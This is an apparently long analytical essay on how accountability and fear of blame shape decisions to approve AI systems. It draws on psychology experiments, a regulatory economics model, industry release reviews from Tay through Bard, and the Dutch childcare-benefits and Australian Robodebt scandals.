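In the usual experiment on accountability, researchers tell some participants, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know what the person they answer to already thinks. That person should be well informed, want an accurate answer and care about how it was reached. People who know which answer their audience wants tend to give it, and those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said.

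In an experiment, Philip Tetlock (1983) gave participants conflicting evidence about a murder case. People usually give too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterward did not.

Release reviews after a scandal often fail to meet these conditions. Reviewers know what reporters and legislators want to hear, and the easiest response is to say it. Reviewers who have approved a similar system have that decision to defend and may resist evidence against it. The same scandal could make a new reviewer too strict and leave the person who approved the last version too lenient.

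The effect of accountability also depends on whom the reviewer answers to. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, tested staff at advertising agencies, rather than students, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the group they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A reviewer who reports to the head of sales and one who reports to the head of safety might therefore both feel accountable but lean towards opposite decisions.

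Some of the caution that looks like fear of blame would exist even if nobody else were judging the decision. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but might itself kill some. Vaccinating would save lives at any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000, yet many participants would accept only a much lower rate. They became more reluctant when told that the deaths would fall on a susceptible group, even though no test could identify its members and the overall risk was the same. The participants faced no publicity for their choices, but they still showed omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting.

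Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) compared process accountability with outcome accountability. They told some participants that they would have to justify how they made their judgements, and told others that only the accuracy of the results would count. Only process accountability improved participants' judgements. A likely reason is that being judged on results motivates people to try harder but doesn't show them what to do differently.

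Later experiments were less encouraging. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which people made predictions from several pieces of information. When each piece mattered separately, as when every extra bedroom adds a fixed amount to the price of a house, process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability. This advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. The title of a further study states its result: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

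Approving an AI system is closer to the harder kind of task. A model's ability to find security flaws is a modest concern if only a few vetted engineers can use it but a serious one if anybody can, so a reviewer can't score each feature separately and add up the results. A reviewer who has to justify each step may work through the checklist more carefully and still misjudge how the features combine. But the research used short tasks with little at stake, while a real review gives people weeks to consult others.

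### When the applicant is the one who complains

Fear of criticism can also make a regulator lenient. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007, a working paper published as a journal article in 2009) explains how, using the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A commission should open a review and cut the price when a power company's costs have fallen, but a review wastes everyone's time if they haven't. The company knows its true costs, but the commissioner has only an estimate. The company complains loudly if the commissioner wrongly opens a review, but keeps the money and says nothing if the commissioner wrongly leaves a high price alone.

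Commissioners in the model want to make good decisions, but they also want future employers and fellow professionals to think them competent. Suppose half of them judge costs correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 60% of the time, and employers can't tell which is which. If all commissioners act on their own estimates, leaving the price alone reveals nothing, and employers go on believing there is a 50% chance that the commissioner is able. A correct review raises that figure to 60%, and a mistaken one lowers it to 20%. By opening a review, an able commissioner can expect to end up at

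0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%,

which is better than staying at 50%. A weaker one can expect

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%.

The weaker commissioner therefore has a reason to leave the price alone even when costs have probably fallen. With these numbers, that reason outweighs the satisfaction of making a right decision if being thought certainly able, rather than certainly weak, is worth more than about 3.3 times that satisfaction. Weaker commissioners still won't always leave prices alone, because then opening a review would prove that a commissioner was able, and they would all want to open one. Leaver shows that they open some reviews and avoid others, so the commission leaves prices alone too often.

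The bias depends on which mistakes outsiders hear about. If the company exposed only mistaken leniency, weaker commissioners would become too tough. If outsiders heard about both kinds of mistake, the bias would disappear, because commissioners could not avoid exposure by favouring either choice.

The same reasoning suggests why a product regulator might swing from leniency to strictness. Before an accident, the applicant has the data, lawyers and motive to attack a refusal, while the people a faulty product will harm don't yet know they are at risk. After an accident, the victims and the press attack the approval. A regulator that wanted only to avoid complaints would therefore approve too much before an accident and refuse too much after one, with the same motive throughout. A company seeking approval for an AI system is in much the same position as the power company, since it usually knows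 more about the system than the regulator does.

Leaver tested the model by comparing commissions with different terms of office. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should worry more about their reputation. When a company's operating expenses were at their lowest, a six-year term instead of a five-year one made the commission about 12 percentage points more likely to open a review in a given year, but the difference disappeared when expenses were at their highest. These results go against the rival theory that companies win regulators over with favours, which predicts that longer terms make regulators more lenient because the two sides have time to build trust.

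Each extra year of term was also associated with household electricity prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household a year, but a home would have to use some 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year to save that much. That is roughly three times the usual American figure, so about $7 is more plausible. States that choose longer terms may also differ in ways that her statistical controls miss, and term length is an indirect measure of concern for reputation.

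### People who oversee machines

Approvers often rely on people to catch a system's mistakes once it is in use. Early experiments on how accountability affects this checking used simple automated aids. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had participants work through simulated flights with an aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer problems and followed bad advice less often. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

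The amount of choice people have affects how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all, and a simulated AI system blocked some of the actions as unsafe. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than those left with two, four or six, but did not hold the developer more responsible. They also made the best decisions, because the system had removed the bad options. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of cases, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

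An official who can only accept an AI system's recommendation may feel equally detached, even though the agency lists them as the human safeguard. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which marketing managers who relied on AI for ethically dubious decisions instead felt more responsible. They may have felt this way because they had chosen to take the advice.

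Judges' use of algorithms provides evidence from real decisions. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail already had a prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 the state kept the same prediction method but added a recommendation that judges not demand money for the release of anyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50%. Some of the rise came from judges who had ignored the predictions before and now had to consider them. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

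Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. In the approval threshold, k falls while p stays the same, which is the reverse of what happens to officials after a scandal. Judges may also have been deferring to the state's wishes, and it would be hard to distinguish the two effects in the data. By the same logic, a published safety standard could lead AI approvers to accept systems they would otherwise have refused, even if they learned nothing new from it about the danger.

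Whether the public really does excuse people who follow an algorithm is less clear:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* | 2,483 people in the Netherlands | Public bodies were as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff |
| Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* | 1,098 people in China | Less blame for errors by AI, or by officials with AI help |
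| Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* | Three representative US samples | No support for the expected effects on blame in court cases |

The Dutch respondents judged discrimination by an algorithm and the Chinese respondents judged mistakes, which people may forgive more readily. The two countries also differ. The Dutch respondents held public bodies less responsible when an outside firm had built the algorithm, which gives an agency a reason to buy one rather than build its own. Kentucky's judges may have expected more protection from blame than voters would have given them, but the blame that decision-makers expect is what affects their decisions.

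### Managers deciding whether to use AI

Some recent experiments ask people to decide as an approver would, though most vary what managers know rather than how accountable they are. In *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, Domin and Klawitter (2025) asked 955 people with management experience whether they would deploy an AI system. They told some that it had "too much ethical risk" and others that it had a risk score of 25%. Those who saw the number were less likely to deploy the system. They may have found it more informative, or thought a recorded number would be harder to explain away later.

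Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos. A video about AI replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of them scored below the average for those who saw a neutral video. It also made them see fewer benefits and more risks in AI. A video about gains in productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers had heard its message before. These managers faced no threat of blame, so when managers turn against AI after a scandal, the news coverage may have changed their beliefs about AI as well as made them fear blame.

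In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants for selective adherence, the habit of following an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The test came shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers didn't find selective adherence, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That would be useful caution, aimed at the fault the scandal had revealed. But the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so these officials may never have had the habit.

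Two further projects address blame. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues were still surveying German and Swiss municipal officials in April 2026 for *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI* (2026). They expect officials to hand decisions to AI when the public backlash could be severe, because an opaque system spreads the responsibility. If they are right, fear of blame could make an agency more willing to adopt AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an experiment that runs until December 2027, varies people's accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors to test how this affects their reliance on it.

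### How caution fades

Blame fades when the public loses interest. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues studied failures in the school exam systems of Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They measured blame in the media each day and estimated how each official response affected the next day's level. A reviewer's k can also fall once reporters stop covering a case, although a lawsuit or a continuing inquiry may keep it high for years.

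Accountability pressure can change decisions only briefly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The share of defendants who broke the terms of their release hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little for safety. The defendants had not become more dangerous before the election or less so after it, so the judges' caution appears to have come from fear of blame. Almog and colleagues cite similar work on baseball's 2026 challenge system, in which umpires adjusted their close calls only briefly after a reversal.

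Memory of a scandal fades more slowly in an agency, as people leave. If 15% of reviewers leave each year, about 44% of those who worked there during a scandal will remain five years later. Their replacements may have read about the inquiry, but they did not see a colleague lose her job. Turnover removes knowledge as well as fear. The reviewer who leaves may be the one who understood why a particular test was necessary, and a successor may drop it as pointless paperwork. Written rules can outlast both the fear and the knowledge, so an agency may keep using a form that reviewers invented to protect themselves long after everyone has forgotten its purpose.

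Years without an accident are evidence of safety, so they justify some relaxation, but usually less than it seems. Suppose reviewers think a type of system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, they should still think there is a 38% chance that the higher figure is right, because even a system that dangerous has a 59% chance of getting through those five years without one. NASA's managers were too reassured by a short run of safe returns before Challenger.

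The calculation also assumes that accidents would have been just as rare without the extra caution. If strict reviews prevented accidents, the good record shows only how safe the system is with those reviews, and an agency that relaxes them can no longer rely on that record.

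## Company release reviews before and after ChatGPT, 2016–2023

Companies can also abandon caution within months. Google refused for years to release a chatbot, then released one less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chatbots still made things up, but Google now risked losing business if it kept refusing.

### Tay and the first review committees

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them taught it to post racist remarks and support for Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the head of research said that Friday that the company was "deeply sorry". Microsoft had no ethics committee that could have refused Tay until it set one up in 2017. Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to *Voice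 mimicry and mind control* (Euronews, 2021), a reprinted Reuters report.

Tay was good evidence against letting a chatbot learn from strangers without supervision, but weaker evidence against chatbots that finish learning before release. Users can goad those into offensive replies too. The embarrassment over Tay affected attitudes toward both kinds, and it made some Google employees uneasy about a chatbot their colleagues were building.

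Google's reviews grew out of a 2018 employee protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to pick out possible drone targets with AI. Google dropped the project, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven AI Principles, which included testing for safety and avoiding unfair bias. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment of each project, senior experts advised, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. In December 2018, Google reported that it had done more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose face-recognition service.

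The committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM could refuse or restrict products, and by 2021 they had done so several times:

| Body | Members | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's ethics committee | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Refused to build a credit-scoring system for a financial firm |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen senior executives and engineers | Held back new services for reading emotions |
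| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in human rights, data science and engineering | Allowed voice-copying software after more than two years, with restrictions |
| IBM's AI ethics board | About 20 department heads | Refused a client's request for face recognition to spot fevers and masks |

The committee unanimously refused the credit-scoring work, although Google Cloud expected such systems to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. It reasoned from evidence that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination, and it then turned down all work on creditworthiness until it could deal with the problem. Google gave up potential revenue, but no rival had a popular credit-scoring product that would have made the loss obvious.

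Many Google products never reached a review committee. Two employees said in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, that reviews were almost entirely voluntary except for research papers, Google Cloud and a few sensitive subjects. Reviewers were also supposed to weigh the harm of not launching a product, such as a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Most reviews ended in approval once the product team made the changes that reviewers suggested.

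### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI finished GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company itself decided to withhold the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a version about 8% of the size instead. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many language researchers disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a response published the next day, set out a case for release but did not conclude that OpenAI had been wrong.

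OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and gave outside researchers access to the versions it was still withholding. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the version below it. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

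The staged release of GPT-2 let OpenAI gather more evidence before deciding whether to release the full model, and the company became less cautious as evidence came in. The evidence was incomplete because spammers don't disclose which software they use, and a small model's harmlessness is only weak evidence that a large one is safe. Other groups had also released larger models by November, so withholding GPT-2 could then prevent only the harm it would add to theirs.

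### LaMDA

The chatbot that worried some Google employees began around 2018 as Meena, a side project of YouTube engineer Daniel De Freitas. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT, later joined him, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The fullest account of what happened to it is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Fox Business that relies partly on unnamed employees.

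After Google described its chatbot Meena in a 2020 research paper, the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they said it did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager. De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to put a demonstration online, and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but no public demonstration. In May 2021, Pichai showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. He later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release. They left at the end of the year and founded Character Technologies, which released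 its own chatbots in 2022.

A Google spokesman said that reviewers had barred the chatbot LaMDA from wider release for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had been through eleven reviews. Two went to the executive council, which chose more testing and stronger safeguards over a quick release. Google said it was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to treat the program as human. In August 2022 it let the public try LaMDA, but only in a few structured demonstrations.

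These were real faults, but executives also had commercial reasons to refuse. They feared that a bad public demonstration would damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A good chatbot could also have hurt that business. In December 2022, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and that someone who gets a direct answer has less reason to click.

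Damage to Google's reputation would count as part of the harm, but lost ad clicks would reduce Google's gain even from a chatbot that worked perfectly. If lost advertising cut the share of the benefit going to the executive in the earlier example from 50% to 5%, the executive's threshold would drop from about 9% to 1%, which would look to outsiders like a new concern for safety.

One refusal may have had more to do with blame. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, said that the company considered releasing a version of it at its May 2022 conference but decided against the release after his conclusions caused controversy inside Google. Google later fired him, so he is hardly a neutral witness. Even if he is right, the episode also supported one of the reviewers' concerns, since a trained engineer had come to see the program as a person.

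### Galactica and "reputational risk"

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers. Scientists soon showed that it could produce confident-sounding nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demo down after about three days. Anyone at Google who had argued against releasing LaMDA probably saw this as support for their position.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Galactica, it made things up, but the public loved it. Meta had presented Galactica as an aid to science, where an invented reference is a serious fault, while people were asking ChatGPT for recipes, jokes and computer code. OpenAI was also a small company with less reputation to lose. Within a month, Google's earlier refusal to release LaMDA looked like a blunder rather than a wise decision, even though LaMDA had not changed.

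At a company meeting in December, Google employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which quotes a CNBC report. He and Pichai defended the caution, and Dean said it was "super important we get this right", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that Dean mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, and that Pichai promised staff "a lot" of AI in the coming year.

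Dean's answer combined a danger to users with a danger to Google. The comparison with a start-up concerned only the danger to Google, because a false answer about medicine harms a reader equally whichever company supplies it. But Google's size was also a reason for caution on the public's behalf, since it could mislead many more users, and they were used to trusting its answers.

### The cost of saying no

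The approval threshold assumed that refusing costs the approver nothing. After ChatGPT, a Google executive who refused could expect to lose users and to take the blame for it. Call that cost L. Approving is then personally worthwhile when (1 − p)cB − pkH is larger than −L, that is, when

p < (cB + L) / (cB + kH).

The executive whose share of the benefit had fallen to 5% had a threshold of 1%. If the executive now also loses a fifth of the total benefit (0.2) by refusing, the threshold rises to 5%, although the system is no safer and a scandal would hurt the executive just as much. The rival may also make a scandal hurt the executive less. TheWrap predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have gone to Google, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. If that halved the executive's share of the harm, the threshold would reach about 10%.

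OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT exposed the downside of Google's refusal to release its own chatbot, and within a fortnight Google staff began criticising that refusal. With drugs, organised patients had to draw attention to the harm from refusals.

### The "code red" and Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" that December and changed how much risk the company would accept, according to Insurance Journal. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review its AI plans, and Google prepared to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023). The LaMDA team received a memo prioritizing a response to ChatGPT over other projects, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*.

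Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executive council to fast-track AI projects. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today, describes a recording in which Jen Gennai, who ran Google's responsible innovation team, recalled his message as "Let's get in line". An internal presentation announced a "Green Lane" for quicker approval and a plan to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

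Gennai told her team that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent" might be enough for fairness, where reviewers had been looking for 99%. If those scores were test pass rates, the permitted failure rate had risen from 1% to between 15% and 20%. Leaders also hoped the public would forgive faults in anything Google called an "experiment". Such a label can be seen as a form of blame avoidance, a way to lower k without changing the product.

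Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In its promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", and several blamed Pichai, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Some of their anger was about Google looking slow beside Microsoft, which had presented a Bing chatbot based on OpenAI's technology the same week. Google could therefore be blamed both for approving a release too quickly and for being late.

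Employees who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar" and reported that its advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to the assessment. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that a group of senior executives made the decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

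Microsoft, which had withdrawn Tay, changed in much the same way. Its ethicists had warned in 2022 about disinformation and false answers, but it launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023. A Microsoft executive wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about what they could fix later. When the chatbot had disturbing conversations with users, Microsoft limited the length of chats but kept the chatbot running. In March it laid off what remained of a team that advised product groups on ethics, although its head of responsible AI said hundreds of others still worked on the subject.

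### Too cautious before or too careless after?

One reading is that ChatGPT showed Google had been too cautious. An estimated 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT by early 2023 without any obvious disaster, so it was reasonable to conclude that a sudden catastrophe was less likely than some had feared. An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard for a review published by Fortune (2023) saw none of the disturbing behaviour that Bing's chatbot had shown, and some Google employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

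However, a few months of use can reveal only harms that appear quickly. Gennai's team had also worried about users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. Such attachment might do no visible damage for a year or more. The benefits that Google had withheld may also have been modest. In *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023), the novelist Robin Sloan said he had tested a writing tool based on LaMDA and found it of little use.

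The other reading is that the old standard was sound and competition weakened it. The order of events supports this. Google's leaders became more willing to take risks in December, before anyone had tested Bard, and the reviewers who assessed it in March still wanted to stop it. In an April interview quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai conceded that nobody in the field had "solved the hallucination problem", the tendency to make things up. Google said it released an imperfect Bard because it often reassesses its conditions for release and because there was a lot of excitement.

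That is strong evidence that competition changed the standard, but it doesn't show that the earlier standard was right. Competition may have corrected a tolerance for risk that Google's advertising business had kept too low. Google also remained somewhat cautious, keeping the child-safety requirement and limiting Bard's first release.

Better evidence would start with the reviewers' predictions. If their reports on LaMDA and Bard gave probabilities for particular harms, researchers could compare them with what happened once millions of people used Bard. Forecasts much too high would suggest over-caution. If the harms occurred about as often as predicted, that would suggest executives were not cautious enough when they set the warnings aside, unless the benefits justified the harms. Researchers would also need LaMDA's safety scores for 2020 to 2023 to see whether it had improved enough to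 pass the old standard.

Knowing which other products got easier reviews would help show whether ChatGPT's record or competition caused the change. ChatGPT's record was a reason to relax about chatbots, but it provided little evidence about software that generates images or monitors what people do on their computers. Google had withheld its image generator, Imagen, in 2022 because of stereotypes and other social biases, even though its own testers complained that competing models would draw people and Google's would not. If Google relaxed the standard for Imagen after ChatGPT without new results on bias, competition would be the more likely cause.

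Later failures offer some evidence that release standards had weakened. In the spring of 2024 Google faced a backlash over AI summaries in its search results, and in June Microsoft delayed Recall, a Windows feature, over privacy and security. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed both to flaws that were already known. Known flaws are stronger evidence of weakened standards than unforeseen ones would have been, though a company can be right to knowingly accept a small flaw for a large benefit.

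## Agencies and employers that use AI, after scandals and leaks, 2018–2026

After automated systems harmed hundreds of thousands of people in the Netherlands and Australia, both governments added rules and checks, but there is little evidence that their officials began to refuse automation. Public agencies might have been expected to refuse much more, because an official who turns down a fraud-detection system loses little beyond the savings it promised. A welfare office has no rival to lose customers to, unlike a technology company that refuses to release a chatbot.

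### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a system that scored childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud and adjusted itself as it processed more cases. Applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). A civil servant had to review each flagged application but could not see why it had scored high. The authorities also had to prove that the system was efficient, which gave them a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

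The system caused only part of the scandal. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office was stopping parents' benefits from 2004, nine years before the system existed, until 2019. A tiny mistake was enough for officials to demand back every cent a family had ever received. The system helped choose which families to investigate, and the harsh rules made an investigation ruinous. Some families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from their families.

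By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in 2018. The junior finance minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice". An election was two months away, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after it. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case. The data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, but the fines came out of public money and no official paid personally.

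### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show earnings for a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns nothing for six months and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next six. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, although she told the truth. The government would then send her a debt notice unless she could disprove the debt with payslips that might be years old.

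Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

Anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand, and lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, so the danger could have been known before approval. But the scheme was expected to save more than A$1 billion, and ministers wanted the savings. Officials had more to fear from disappointing a minister than from harming people on benefits, who could do little to fight back.

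It took years for the officials to be blamed. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. A royal commission, set up in 2022 after a change of government, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those who had left the service received no formal penalty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

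Nine years passed before an official who helped launch the scheme in 2015 was found to have committed misconduct. For an approver with a budget to meet this year, a penalty that distant and uncertain adds little to k, the share of the harm the approver expects to bear.

### Registers and named officials

The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022 and set up an algorithm supervisor within the data protection authority the following month. It also promoted a test of each algorithm's effects on human rights. Amnesty International (2023) objected that neither the register nor the test was binding and that the supervisor lacked powers and money. It concluded that the policy could not prevent another benefits scandal.

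Audits support part of that criticism. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms for *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and six did not meet its standards. Its 2024 report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, covered AI at 70 government organisations. The court found 120 systems in regular use and 167 in experiments, but only 5% of the systems appeared in the register, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because systems without that label would avoid strict EU rules.

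Officials who had become too frightened to approve anything would probably not behave this way. They may still be avoiding blame, since a harmless label makes a system's approval easier to defend, at least until something goes wrong, without making the system less dangerous. Some agencies may lack staff. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, has noted that smaller organisations more often lag behind because they have limited capacity to control new technology.

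Australia placed more emphasis on making named people accountable. Since September 2024, a federal policy has required agencies to name an official accountable for AI. It gave them until February 2025 to publish a statement on how they use AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, adds requirements for named owners of individual AI uses, an internal register and impact assessments. The royal commission had recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted this in principle and opened a consultation in November 2024.

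Committee members can accept more risk because they share the blame. A single named owner is therefore likely to be more careful, perhaps too careful. The Australian policy makes excessive caution a little less likely by asking for an assessment of the system's benefits and risks, which the owner can later use as a defence.

### Whether officials began to refuse

Dutch agencies and cities have stopped several systems since the scandal broke, but for different reasons:

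| System | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, national government | Combined personal data to look for welfare fraud | A court ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to privacy |
| Student-grant checks | Chose students to investigate for fraud | A minister halted it in June 2023 after journalists reported that most of the accused had a migrant background |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Chose welfare applications to investigate | The city dropped it in November 2023 after a disappointing pilot |

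Amsterdam's decision looks most like caution based on evidence. The city had tried to build a fair system and corrected biases it found in testing, but during a live pilot new biases appeared and the system did no better than caseworkers. The benefits scandal probably made the city test more thoroughly, but the results were reason enough to stop.

The student-grant system is better evidence against a general spread of fear. It did much the same job as the childcare system, yet it stayed in use for more than two years after the cabinet resigned. If everyone who ran a fraud-detection system had become afraid, somebody would probably have stopped this one sooner. In February 2026, according to NL Times, the police also gave up CAS, an algorithm that predicted where crimes would occur, but that was five years after the resignation.

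The benefits scandal was also one reason Dutch officials began to question whether tools that automatically select cases for checking needed a specific basis in law, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of their use by public bodies. An agency that waits for a lawyer's answer may be right to be cautious, because Robodebt's central fault was that nobody with authority had settled the same kind of doubt.

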